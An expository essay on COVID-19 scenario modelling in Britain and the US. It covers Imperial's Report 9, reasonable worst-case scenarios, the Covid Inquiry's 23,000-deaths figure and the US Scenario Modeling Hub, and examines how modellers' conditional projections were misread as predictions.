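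The estimate of 20,000 deaths turned out to be much too low, and Britain passed it before the end of April. When Ferguson returned to the committee in June, according to Science|Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths*, he said that his estimate of 7,000 to 20,000 had been so far out because many more people had already been infected by March than anyone knew. This error is more serious than the supposed error in the 510,000 figure, which can't be checked against events because it assumed Britain would do nothing. The 20,000 can be checked because it assumed the lockdown that took place. Critics in March had taken this lower figure as the truth that Ferguson was finally admitting.

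### Running the model again

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) at the University of Edinburgh repeated the Report 9 simulations in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. The program behind Report 9 was still unpublished, so they used CovidSim, a public version that the Imperial team had rebuilt with outside help. They simulated each policy ten times over 800 days, and the average results were essentially the same as the original ones. Chance alone changed the number of deaths by about 5% and the date of the peak by about five days.

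Rice and colleagues then compared the model with Britain's recorded deaths. It matched them well if R0 was between 3.0 and 3.5 and the epidemic had started earlier than the report assumed. To fit the data, the team set their simulations to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, mostly among people infected before the lockdown began. On those numbers, keeping the total to 20,000 was already almost impossible on the day Ferguson mentioned that figure. But Rice and colleagues chose R0 after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that changing other values could have fitted the data equally well. Their work shows that the software did what the report said it did, but it is weaker evidence that the model had the right structure.

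None of the mitigation policies brought total deaths below 200,000 without a vaccine, which supports the report's case against mitigation. More surprisingly, the March tables already showed that adding school and university closures to the best mitigation policy raised deaths from about 258,000 to around 350,000. The closures suppress the first wave, so fewer people become immune, and the virus returns when all the measures end after three or four months. It spreads among the young first and reaches the elderly just as they stop distancing.

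Tes' *Closing schools may increase Covid deaths, warn experts* (2020) reported this finding to teachers under a headline that mentioned neither the three-month limit nor the absence of a vaccine. In the report's suppression scenarios, where the measures return whenever cases rise, adding school closures to the other three measures reduces deaths from at least 85,000 to 39,000 or fewer. In the same model, then, closing schools can increase or reduce deaths, depending on what happens afterwards. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre had worried that people would take the result out of context and apply it to the wave then under way.

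A team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań tested how uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs affects its outputs, which neither the original report nor the re-run had covered. With advice from Imperial, the team narrowed the program's 940 inputs down to the 19 that affected projected deaths most, gave each a plausible range instead of a single value, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. Relative to their averages, the outputs varied about three times as much as the inputs in the stricter scenario and about twice as much in the looser one. Three inputs accounted for half or more of the variation in the outputs: how long people carry the virus before they become infectious, and two that depend on human behaviour, how well distancing works and how soon cases isolate.

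For the stricter scenario, with R0 at 2.4 and a policy close to the best in the table, the report had given 8,700 deaths. The average of the 3,000 runs was nearly twice as high, not far below 20,000, and a few runs reached five or six times the original figure. A minister who had seen the whole distribution would have had good reason to doubt that 20,000 was a ceiling. But the distribution was still too narrow. Actual deaths rose sooner and higher than the model allowed in the stricter scenario, and the looser one, with R0 at 2.6, captured them only somewhat better. Varying the 19 inputs could not make up for an R0 that was too low and a modelled epidemic that started too late.

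### People who stay at home unasked

The most common criticism of the 510,000 figure is that any population would change its habits during such an epidemic. At the peak, more than 20 people in every 100,000 would have died each day. Long before that, many people would have stopped going to pubs and offices and kept their parents indoors, whatever the government said. In Lofa County, Liberia, an epidemic had already departed quickly from its projection when people became afraid of it.

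Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, illustrate how sensitive a model can be to this. They added feedback to a simple epidemic model, so that people reduced transmission as the epidemic developed. Even weak feedback delayed the peak by up to 50%. Their model is far cruder than Imperial's and does not directly estimate the British total, but a projection without such feedback will tend to put the peak too early and too high.

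Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged this. They had no data to estimate how strongly Britons would react to a new disease, and any figure would have been a guess that critics could attack as too high or too low. A scenario with no reaction is at least clear. The 510,000 is also too low in one respect, because it excludes the extra deaths from hospitals running out of beds, even though demand for critical care would have been over 30 times the supply.

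The gap between 510,000 deaths and 39,000 overstates the benefit of government policy, because it includes the effect of precautions that people would have taken to some extent without a lockdown. Anyone deciding whether compulsory measures are justified needs to know how much they add to voluntary ones, and the report had no scenario for that comparison. Even a rough estimate, with a wide range, for a population that took precautions without government orders would have been more useful to a minister than a more exact figure for a population that never reacts. The Ferret, a Scottish fact-checking site, later wrote that the 500,000 figure was "not a prediction of how many people would die". That is right in substance, though the report's own wording was "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths".

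### The objection to raw output

One philosopher of science has raised a more basic objection, which would hold even if the team had chosen every input correctly. A simulation's output describes simulated people. Turning it into a claim about Britain requires something like a map's key, to specify what in the model corresponds to what in the country, and how closely. Modellers learn to make these connections in their training and rarely write them down, but ministers lack that training. Report 9 varied its inputs and policies but never discussed how far its results might be off because its simulated Britain lacked care homes and essential workers. On this argument, the team should not have given the government its numbers as statements about the real country, even with the condition attached.

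The philosopher proposes two remedies, both borrowed from the IPCC. Modellers should say how much confidence they have in each finding, based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement between different models. They should also adjust the output for the model's known weaknesses and explain the adjustment so that others can dispute it. They would move the range up if they knew the model ran low, and widen it if they only distrusted the model. For the unmitigated branch, Report 9 might have started from the 410,000 to 550,000 deaths in its table, extended that range to allow for uncertainty in the fatality ratio, and extended it again for everything the model left out.

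In the team's defence, the report reached ministers alongside other modelling. It was one of four papers that went to the government's advisory group of epidemic modellers, and the other three used models with different structures. The group gave no death tolls in its joint statement of 16 March. It judged it "very unlikely" that isolation, quarantine and the protection of vulnerable people would keep intensive care from being overwhelmed, and "likely" that adding general distancing and school closures would control the epidemic. This comes close to meeting the objection. But the group did not explain in the statement how it had weighed the four models, so nobody outside could judge whether the wording was justified. The government's website also warns that the results are not a forecast, but readers cannot tell from such a general warning how large the error could be.

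The team was also short of time, with cases doubling perhaps every three days, and a careful account of a model's faults takes longer to write than a table. But the team had worked with the influenza version of the model for years and could have listed the main omissions in a paragraph, without new data or more computing.

It is less certain that the adjustment would have helped. Experts' hopes and values affect both their judgements and the models they build, but a program at least gives the same answer to everyone who runs it. When Ferguson gave evidence to Parliament on 25 March, he drew on simulations but said what he expected to happen, whereas the report had given only model output. He was "reasonably confident" that hospitals would cope nationally. His figure for deaths was badly wrong. The proposal does require experts to publish their reasons, and a written account might have exposed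 the weak point, which was his assumption about how many people already had the virus, but it might also have repeated the mistake.

The case for suppression could have survived many qualifications. Even if the report had overstated the mitigated peak by a factor of four, hospitals would still have needed twice the beds they could provide. This weakens a last defence of the bare numbers, which is that they got the government to act and a paper full of qualifications might not have.

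## Britain's reasonable worst-case scenarios, 2009 to 2021

In early 2020, before Report 9 appeared, British government planners were preparing for up to 80% of the population to catch the new virus, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* notes. They called this the reasonable worst-case scenario, a term that officials also use for floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. It is a planning tool that hospitals and councils use to judge how much trouble to prepare for. But when such figures reached the public, many people and some ministers took them for predictions.

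### How officials set a reasonable worst case

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, describes a reasonable worst case as "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of a risk" and adds that it is not a prediction. The philosophers Bradley and Roussos quote this definition in *Following the Science* and examine how officials applied it to COVID-19.

To choose a reasonable worst-case scenario, planners in principle list the forms an emergency could take, discard the very unlikely ones and keep the most harmful of the rest. The guidance for the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis, does not define "very unlikely". The National Risk Register, the government's public list of the emergencies it plans for, requires a chance of at least 1 in 20,000. Scenarios with a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance both meet this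 threshold, so the label "reasonable worst case" conveys almost nothing about how likely a scenario is.

Epidemics add a further difficulty because the severity of the worst plausible outcome depends on what the government does, which its own advisers cannot sensibly predict. SPI-M-O, the group of epidemic modellers that reports to SAGE, therefore settled the policy first. For its May 2020 planning scenario, it agreed with SAGE and the Cabinet Office's emergency planners how far to ease the lockdown, and together they then chose values for R, the number of people each case infects. By September, COBR, the government's emergency committee, was agreeing the scenario, including the policies it assumed, according to SAGE minutes that Bradley and Roussos mention.

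Bradley and Roussos conclude that the result was the worst case assuming R took the agreed values, not a reasonable worst case. They suggest that this may explain why actual outcomes were often worse.

The official inquiry into the pandemic defines the term differently. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a reasonable worst case is the worst that could realistically happen "if no countermeasures were put in place". The 80% scenario of early 2020 fits that definition, but the one from May does not, because it included countermeasures. Within a few months, officials had used the same term for scenarios with and without a government response.

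### Swine flu in July 2009

A new influenza virus, H1N1, spread from North America in the spring of 2009. On 16 July, England's chief medical officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, published planning assumptions for the health service. At worst, 30% of the population would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die. At best, the figures would be 5% and 0.1%. With a British population of about 62 million, anyone can reproduce the death tolls:

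| Share who fall ill | Share of the ill who die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 3,100 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 18,600 |
| 30% | 0.35% | 65,100 |

Newspapers led with the worst case of 65,000 deaths. Officials lowered it to 19,000 in September, which is the figure in the middle row of the table, rounded up, and to 1,000 in October. The virus killed 457 people in Britain, according to the official count.

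These were real revisions, unlike the supposed retraction of Report 9. The scenario stayed the same, but its most important input changed as doctors learned how mild most infections were. Early estimates of a disease's fatality rate tend to be too high because mild cases that never reach hospital go uncounted.

Dame Deirdre Hine's official review in 2010 and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2011 advised the government to give a most likely case alongside the worst one. The committee also suspected that officials based their worst cases partly on how much the government was willing to spend on preparations.

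A most likely case would have given newspapers a second number to print, and readers a reason to ask why the two differed. It might not have been accurate, though. Even the lowest of the July figures, 3,100, was almost seven times the eventual toll, so any figure within the range would have been too high. The greater advantage comes when officials later lower a most likely figure, because they can explain that they have changed their view of what will happen. Lowering a worst case only rules something out, but the public may still conclude that officials were wrong.

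### The chart of 31 October 2020

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced a second lockdown for England on live television. His scientific advisers showed a chart of possible deaths over the winter if the government brought in no new restrictions. It contained curves from several modelling groups, and the highest, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, passed 4,000 deaths a day in December. The worst day of the spring had been nearer 1,000. Johnson also made clear that the projections assumed no new restrictions, saying that deaths could run at several thousand a day unless the government acted.

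The modellers had produced the curve about three weeks earlier as one of several provisional worst cases. The epidemic's growth had since slowed, and the Cambridge group had already lowered its estimates. Viewers who knew where to look could have seen the problem, because the curve showed around 1,000 deaths a day by the beginning of November, several times the true number. Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford and a critic of the lockdowns, pointed this out within days.

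The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official figures, issued a statement on 5 November. It said the government had not consistently published the information behind its data in good time, which could confuse the public and undermine confidence. It wanted the government to publish the assumptions behind the chart. The complaint was more about openness than accuracy, and it was justified, because nobody outside government could check on the night the chart was presented how old the curve was or what assumptions it was based on.

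Hallett records that ministers used these draft scenarios to help make the public case for the lockdown, and that the press and some politicians then heavily attacked modellers "when reality did not match these 'predictions'". The scenarios assumed no new restrictions, but England went into lockdown on 5 November, so reality could not have matched them. The comparison with deaths at the start of November was fair, because the lockdown could not yet have affected them, but a comparison with deaths in December was not.

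Deaths in Britain rose above 1,200 a day in January 2021, but this does not show that the chart was right. Alpha, a more transmissible variant that the October modellers did not know about, drove much of the increase.

The government's decision depended on whether hospitals would run out of beds within weeks, so it did not need a curve that extended into the new year. The advisers had projections for those weeks and showed them at the same press conference, though officials had to correct some of these figures a few days later. An error in the growth rate has much less time to compound over six weeks than it had in the Ebola projection.

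### Omicron in December 2021

The Omicron variant reached Britain in November 2021 and spread faster than any earlier variant. In mid-December, SPI-M-O published scenarios in which deaths in England peaked at between 600 and 6,000 a day if the government added nothing to the limited measures already in force, such as masks and working from home. Most of that tenfold range came from uncertainty about how far Omicron could evade immunity and how well booster vaccinations would work. The modellers assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing, rather than varying severity in the same way.

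Reports from South Africa described Omicron as milder, but the population there was younger and many people had already had the virus, so British scientists were right to be cautious. They could still have shown what a milder variant would mean. If the number of infections stays the same, deaths change in proportion to severity. If Omicron were 40% as severe as Delta, 600 to 6,000 deaths a day would have become 240 to 2,400. If it were 20% as severe, the range would have been 120 to 1,200.

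On 18 December, Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley on Twitter why the published scenarios did not include a milder Omicron. Medley, an epidemiologist who co-chaired SPI-M-O, replied that such a scenario would not inform anything, because decision-makers are mostly interested in situations where they have to make a decision. Nelson asked whether the modellers therefore left out equally likely outcomes that would need no restrictions. Medley answered that they generally modelled what officials asked them to.

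Critics took this as a confession that the government ordered frightening scenarios to justify restrictions. The evidence suggests instead that the modellers were trying to guess which results would be useful. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that requests to model very specific policies had overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Working to anticipated policy could also make the modellers' results less alarming. John Edmunds, another member, said that the group had been slow to model a lockdown in early March 2020 because it was unclear whether politicians would accept one. The modellers were making the same kind of guess when they left out a mild virus in December 2021.

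Medley's principle is still a poor one for the decision ministers faced. They had to choose between acting and waiting, and the case for waiting depended on how likely it was that no further measures would be needed. Without the scenario in which waiting is the right choice, ministers could not weigh the harm of unnecessary restrictions.

On 20 December, the cabinet decided against further restrictions for England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened some of theirs after Christmas. Deaths across the UK peaked in January at an average of under 300 a day, less than half the lowest figure in the range. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces inquiry findings that an estimated 5 million people were infected at the peak. Lower severity, together with vaccination and earlier infections, therefore explains the gap better than a small wave.

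The good outcome does not prove that the cabinet judged the risk correctly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* counts more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. It finds that all four governments' approaches carried some risk, and says that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. The 600 to 6,000 scenario assumed that same severity. It was reasonable to publish, as long as other scenarios appeared next to it.

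### The case against choosing policy by the worst case

Bradley and Roussos distinguish two uses of a reasonable worst case. Organisations such as hospitals use it "downstream", to prepare for an epidemic whose course they cannot control. Governments use it "upstream" when they base national policy on it. Bradley and Roussos accept only the downstream use.

They argue that the upstream use is circular. A hospital has to treat the course of the epidemic as given, but a government's own measures help to determine R, and so which outcomes are plausible. A minister cannot defend a lockdown as the best response to a worst case that itself depends on whether there is a lockdown. They say this confuses a policy's consequences with the state of the world in which the government adopts it.

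Modellers can answer the charge of circularity by calculating a separate worst case for each policy, so that ministers can choose the policy with the least bad one. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. It is coherent, but it is still open to the other objection, that a single scenario leaves out information needed for the decision. An invented example shows how much is lost. Suppose ministers can choose light or strict measures, and the numbers combine deaths, lost income and every other harm on one scale.

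| | Mild virus | Middling virus | Severe virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light measures | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Strict measures | 70 | 75 | 90 |

In the worst case, strict measures do slightly less harm than light ones, 90 against 100. But light measures do far less harm if the virus is mild or middling. If those two viruses are equally likely, strict measures have the lower expected harm only when the chance of the severe virus exceeds 84%. A minister who sees only the right-hand column cannot tell this.

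Bradley and Roussos compare two hypothetical situations, one in which every plausible scenario has an R between 1 and 3, and another in which the range is 2 to 3. Both have the same worst case, an R of 3, but in the first the epidemic might barely grow even without new measures, while in the second it is certain to grow quickly. Bradley and Roussos recommend that scientists report the whole range and, as the IPCC does, how much confidence they have in it. For instance, scientists might have low confidence in a best estimate of 1.1 but high confidence that R lies between 1 and 1.2.

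Bradley and Roussos also criticise SAGE for judging which scenario was worst by infections, hospital admissions and deaths. The scenario with the most deaths may not do the most damage once lost schooling, mental illness and poverty are counted. They want SAGE to commission models that combine these effects, as climate researchers routinely do. That would be difficult in the first weeks of an epidemic, when even the basic properties of the virus are uncertain.

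Hallett later found a similar gap in the economic analysis. The Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that it had not been possible to model the overall cost of a lockdown meaningfully, so ministers had health scenarios without economic costs. In September 2020, when scientists were proposing a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, a briefing for the chancellor called the idea "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one.

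Bradley and Roussos have weaker evidence for their claim that the government based its decisions on the worst case "and only it". They acknowledge that COBR's discussions are not public, so they are partly inferring how ministers reasoned. In March 2020, at least, ministers also had Report 9 and its table of alternatives.

### The case for it in planning capacity

The same authors describe a regional health manager who has to decide how many beds to clear by cancelling routine operations. She has good reason to prepare for more patients than she expects, because leaving a bed empty does much less harm than having no bed for a patient.

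Suppose an unused bed does 1 unit of harm, because an operation was cancelled to clear it, and a missing bed does 19. If p is the chance that she will need one more bed, clearing it is worthwhile when 19 × p is greater than 1 × (1 − p), or when p is above 5%. She should therefore keep clearing beds until the chance of needing the next one falls to 5%. That number of beds will be well above the most likely demand, so she would be badly short if she planned from the most likely case alone.

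To find the right number of beds, the manager needs to know how likely each level of demand is, but the official worst-case scenario has no probability attached. Whoever picks the scenario therefore decides, in effect, how cautious she will be. The practical argument for still using a single figure is that hospitals, mortuaries and oxygen suppliers all need to prepare for the same epidemic. If each worked from its own estimate, the hospital might have beds for 1,000 patients and oxygen for 400.

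A planning figure can also be too low, or describe the wrong threat. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024), the government's worst-case scenarios in 2019 allowed for as many as 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only a few hundred from any other new infectious disease, the category that COVID-19 fell into. The inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk.

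### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found about ministers and models

The inquiry's second report, which covers political decisions, came out on 20 November 2025. In the chapter on scientific advice, Hallett writes that ministers "failed to grasp" the difference between forecasts and scenario modelling. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told her that the scenarios "were not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions".

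Ministers had difficulty with other technical material as well as scenarios. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his evening notes that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Someone who does not understand doubling will find it hard to see why a week's delay matters, or why a curve that is slightly too steep in October is far too high by December. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material.

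Most of this evidence comes from advisers and officials, who had an interest in blaming ministers for the misunderstanding. The modeller Matthew Keeling spread the blame more evenly. He said politicians often asked questions far beyond the scope of any model, while modellers found it difficult to convey the subtleties and uncertainties. The October chart is also hard to call a purely ministerial failure, since the government's own scientific advisers presented it on television.

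The modellers also tried to explain their work. Angela McLean, who became co-chair of SPI-M-O in March 2020, briefed journalists and arranged for two modellers to join the government's COVID-19 taskforce part-time. From January 2021, she often attended the taskforce's meetings to answer questions. SPI-M-O also wrote explanatory papers for ministers. Hallett finds that the misunderstandings persisted throughout the pandemic despite these efforts.

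Her main remedy is nonetheless more explanation. She proposes a short training module on core scientific and modelling concepts, ready to give to ministers, officials and communications staff at the start of an emergency. The proposal is in the chapter's text but not among the report's numbered recommendations. Training could well help with the basic vocabulary, but a single course at the start of a crisis would have to achieve more than two years of briefings from some of the country's leading modellers did.

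Two other proposals would change the information ministers and the public receive, so they don't rely on training. Hallett says that SAGE's minutes should state how confident the group is in each conclusion and explain the sources of uncertainty. SAGE did this only occasionally during the pandemic, and Whitty told her that it should have done so from the beginning. Her fourth recommendation is that governments publish technical advice as early as possible during an emergency, unless there is a good reason not to. If officials had followed that rule in October 2020, journalists could have checked the age and assumptions of the 4,000-a-day curve before the broadcast.

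Confidence ratings would also reduce a drawback of giving ministers a single consensus view. After swine flu, Hine recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice", and SAGE's practice of issuing consensus minutes grew out of this. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, complained that the minutes left out minority views and so steered ministers towards a limited set of options. Hallett thinks the consensus approach worked on balance, since a prime minister faced with disagreeing experts would probably ask which one to believe. But if the minutes don't state a level of confidence, ministers can mistake a narrow agreement for settled fact.

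### The inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths

The most widely reported number in Hallett's report came from a model. The inquiry wrote in its executive summary that if the government had imposed a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than it did, there would have been about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England up to 1 July.

The 48% came from Neil Ferguson's evidence and from a study by Knock and others, his colleagues at Imperial College London. They fitted a model to the first wave in England and then reran it with earlier measures. The inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the modelled deaths from the actual deaths. Like Report 9's 510,000, the 23,000 is a counterfactual that nobody can check against events.

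The 48% figure does not look too high, given how fast infections were growing. In a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimated that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which means they multiplied by 3.2 to 3.7 in a week. If every measure had come a week earlier and had worked equally well, the first wave would have been smaller by the same factor, with around 70% fewer deaths. Medical Xpress (June 2020) reported Ferguson telling members of Parliament that an earlier lockdown could have halved the death toll.

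The estimate was very uncertain, however. A version of the study summarised by Medical Xpress (December 2020) estimated that acting a week earlier would have reduced deaths from 36,700 to 15,700, with a 95% interval from 8,900 to 26,800, so it could have saved between 9,900 and 27,800 lives. The central estimate was a 57% reduction, whereas the inquiry used 48%, from another version of the same research. The interval covers only the uncertainties included in the model. It excludes, for example, the possibility that people would have complied less readily with a lockdown when fewer of their neighbours were ill.

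The executive summary mentioned none of this uncertainty. The chair's spoken summary, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report – Chair's Statement*, describes the same result more carefully. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), cites even more cautious wording from the main report.

| Where the inquiry gave the figure | How it put the finding |
|---|---|
| Main report | It is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect |
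| Chair's statement | "The evidence suggests" that deaths "would have been reduced" |
| "In Brief" summary | "Modelling shows" that there "would have been" fewer deaths |
| Executive summary | "Modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" |

The main report is 800 pages long, and far more people read the summaries. The press sometimes went further. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quoted the inquiry's wording in its article but filed the story under the claim that the delay "led to" 23,000 excess deaths. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, by contrast, attributed the figure to modelling produced in 2021.

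Heneghan and his Oxford colleague Tom Jefferson quickly accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled historical fact, as GB News reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. A writer at UnHerd (2025) complained that the inquiry had ignored studies of the harms of lockdowns. That objection is about whether an earlier lockdown would have been justified despite those harms, and it would apply even if the 23,000 figure were exactly right. Christina Pagel, a mathematician who had called for stronger measures during the pandemic, defended the inquiry's broader conclusion. She reads the report as showing that governments could have prevented tens of thousands of deaths over the first two waves.

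In February 2026, Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote a letter about the inquiry's wording, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. He argued that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the 48% figure and could mislead the public. He did not dispute the inquiry's conclusions about timing, and he wrote in an advisory capacity because inquiry reports lie outside his statutory remit.

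Humpherson also raised a more serious problem, which was that the executive summary mentioned only the lockdown, although the model had changed the timing of other measures too. His office had asked Ferguson exactly what the model had changed. On 16 March 2020, a week before the lockdown, the government had asked people to work from home and avoid unnecessary contact. The model moved both steps a week earlier, the voluntary measures to 9 March and the lockdown to 16 March.

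The 23,000 includes lives saved by starting the voluntary measures earlier, so a lockdown on 16 March by itself would have saved fewer. Humpherson did not say how many fewer. In the model, people were already keeping apart from 9 March, during a week in which infections would otherwise have more than tripled. If only the lockdown had moved, the virus would have spread unchecked until 16 March, as it actually did. The inquiry had left out the condition that the voluntary measures also moved before any journalist saw the figure, but it was not wholly to blame, because the Imperial paper had not spelled this out either.

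Replying for the inquiry, Connah accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and that the executive summary had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty, but he defended the finding itself. He wrote that Hallett had relied on all the evidence, in which there was a consensus that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that the model only illustrated this. A witness who thinks better policies could have avoided lockdowns altogether partly supports this account. He recalls in an allAfrica article that most witnesses favoured one week, although Matt Hancock, the former health secretary, favoured three. But many of these witnesses had probably read the Imperial estimates, so their agreement is not entirely independent of the model.

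Connah said that Ferguson's clarification about the voluntary measures "does not change the position". The finding that earlier action would have saved many lives still stands, but the executive summary attributes 23,000 lives to one decision when the model had changed two. This matters to the inquiry's own argument because Hallett also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced restrictions sooner. The combined figure does not show how much voluntary measures could have achieved without compulsion.

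Connah promised stronger checks on the statistics in future summaries, with eight more reports due in the following months. He also said the inquiry would publish his letter alongside the report.

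## The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

British ministers often saw a single severe scenario with no probability attached. In the United States, university and government researchers took a different approach when they set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020. Every two or three months, the hub published a set of scenarios, usually four, and several independent teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each.

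The hub's founders wanted to avoid a problem from the first wave. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023) write in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* that modelling teams had studied different measures under different assumptions, so officials could not easily compare the results and had to decide on lockdowns without any collective evidence.

### From a question to an ensemble

A round usually began with a question from public health officials, often at the CDC. In weekly calls, officials, modellers and the hub's coordinators turned the question into scenarios and agreed which assumptions all the teams would share. Any team that followed the specification could take part, and four to nine did in each of the first 16 rounds. The teams ran their models separately, discussed the results together and could then revise them. A facilitator encouraged quieter members to speak and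 checked that everyone understood the scenarios in the same way, since two teams with different ideas of "low vaccine uptake" might otherwise seem to disagree about the disease. On average, five weeks passed between the final wording of the scenarios and publication.

The teams made their own assumptions about anything the scenarios didn't specify, such as the effect of winter weather, so the differences between their results gave some idea of the structural uncertainty.

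Each team submitted a range of outcomes with probabilities, and the coordinators combined these into an ensemble. The result depends heavily on how they are combined. Suppose one model puts next month's deaths between 900 and 1,100 and another puts them between 2,900 and 3,100. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 1,900 to 2,100, a range to which both models give very low probability. The hub used a version of this method at first, but in spring 2021 it switched to averaging the probabilities, which is known as a linear opinion pool. In the example, this gives each model's range half the probability, and the combined range runs from about 900 to 3,100. The first method treats the models as imprecise measurements of the same quantity, while the second treats them as rival hypotheses, which is much better suited to projections several months ahead. To keep one outlying model from stretching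 the range too far, the coordinators usually left out the highest and lowest probabilities at each point before averaging.

Combining models week by week can also hide a peak. If three models project equally sharp waves in different weeks, the ensemble may show one long, low wave that none of them projected. The hub later began asking teams for 100 individual simulated epidemics as well, which preserve the peaks.

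### Round 9 as a two-by-two table

In September 2021, as the Delta wave was peaking, American officials were considering whether to extend vaccination to children aged 5 to 11. The hub's ninth round combined that decision with an uncertainty outside anyone's control, which was whether a variant 50% more transmissible than the viruses then circulating would emerge in mid-November.

Borchering, Mullany and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children*, pooled the results of nine teams to estimate how many cases vaccination would prevent among people of all ages between 1 November and 12 March. The bottom row of the table gives their estimates. The totals above it are approximations, calculated by dividing the number of cases prevented by the percentage reduction.

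| | No new variant | More transmissible variant |
|---|---|---|
| Children not vaccinated | 6.0 million cases | 8.5 million cases |
| Children vaccinated | 5.5 million cases | 7.7 million cases |
| Cases prevented by vaccination | 430,000 (7.2%) | 860,000 (10.1%) |

Comparing the first two rows within a column shows the effect of the policy, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the variant. Vaccination reduces cases in both columns, so an official who didn't know whether a variant was coming could still see that it would help. The models also projected about 47,000 fewer hospital admissions without the variant and 93,000 fewer with it. Projected deaths fell by 9.2% without the variant and 12.3% with it, although the 95% interval for the 9.2% figure ran from a 20% reduction to a 2% increase.

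Officials cannot always make a choice from such a table alone. If vaccination had helped in one column and done harm in the other, they would have needed to know how likely each scenario was. This table also left out the cost of the programme and the school days it might save. More seriously, the modellers assumed vaccines would work as well against the new variant as against Delta, so neither column showed what would happen if a variant evaded immunity.

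### Six purposes for a set of scenarios

Runge and colleagues distinguish six purposes for which modellers design scenarios. They sorted the hub's first 17 rounds by purpose, working partly from notes taken at the time.

| Purpose | What differs between the scenarios | What users can learn | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Policies | What each policy would achieve | 3 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Unknowns | Which unknown affects the result most | 1 |
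| Situational awareness | Unknowns | What may be coming, so that they can prepare | 6 |
| Horizon scanning | Unknowns, at their plausible extremes | Which surprises might call for new measures | 1 |
| Forecasting | Unknowns, with a probability for each scenario | What to expect overall | 0 |
| Value of information | A policy and an unknown | Whether the best policy depends on the unknown | 6 |

Round 9 used a value-of-information design. In decision analysis, information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Vaccination came out ahead with and without the variant, so officials had no reason to wait until they knew which they would face. In all six rounds of this kind, the preferred policy was the same in both columns. Runge and colleagues call this a relief for decision makers, but also ask whether the hub had picked the unknowns that mattered most.

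A set of scenarios designed for one purpose can mislead people who use it for another. Round 4, in March 2021, compared vaccination and distancing policies for the CDC. Its four scenarios differed only in those policies, which made the comparison fair. But a hospital manager who used the round to plan summer staffing would have had no scenario for the Delta variant, which became dominant in June.

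Treating a value-of-information set as a forecast causes a different problem. The four totals for Round 9 average about 6.9 million cases. Using that average as a forecast would assume that the variant had a 50% chance of emerging and that the government had a 50% chance of choosing vaccination. Horizon scanning carries the opposite risk to Round 4, because its scenarios are deliberately extreme and will look alarmist to anyone who reads them as forecasts.

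Gerlee and colleagues object that the list omits persuasion, which was the purpose of many projections in spring 2020. Under decision making, Runge and colleagues do mention the CDC's Ebola projections as an attempt to nudge officials towards new options. But persuasion deserves its own category, because modellers who want to persuade have a reason to choose a frightening contrast, and users need to know that.

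### How the press reported Round 9

NPR reported the results on the day of their release in *Is The Worst Over? Models Predict A Steady Decline In COVID Cases Through March* (2021), carried by Michigan Public. In the article, NPR explained that there were four scenarios. Infections would fall from about 140,000 a day to about 9,000 by March with vaccination and no new variant, or to just below 50,000 with a new variant.

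Most of the other headlines also dropped the conditions, including Becker's Hospital Review's *US likely to miss big winter COVID-19 surge, analyst models predict* and Fortune's *New models show COVID cases could drop tremendously through March* (Morris, 2021). Salon's *Experts say the now-waning delta surge may be the last major COVID-19* (2021) went further, suggesting there might be no more major waves. Block Club Chicago's *Worst of COVID-19 could be over if kids get vaccinated* (2021) was an exception, and its full headline also included the condition about variants. Long Beach Post's *Researchers predict stable decline in COVID-19 through March 2022* reported the least favourable scenario in the body of the article as 66,787 cases a day, a far more precise figure than the models could justify.

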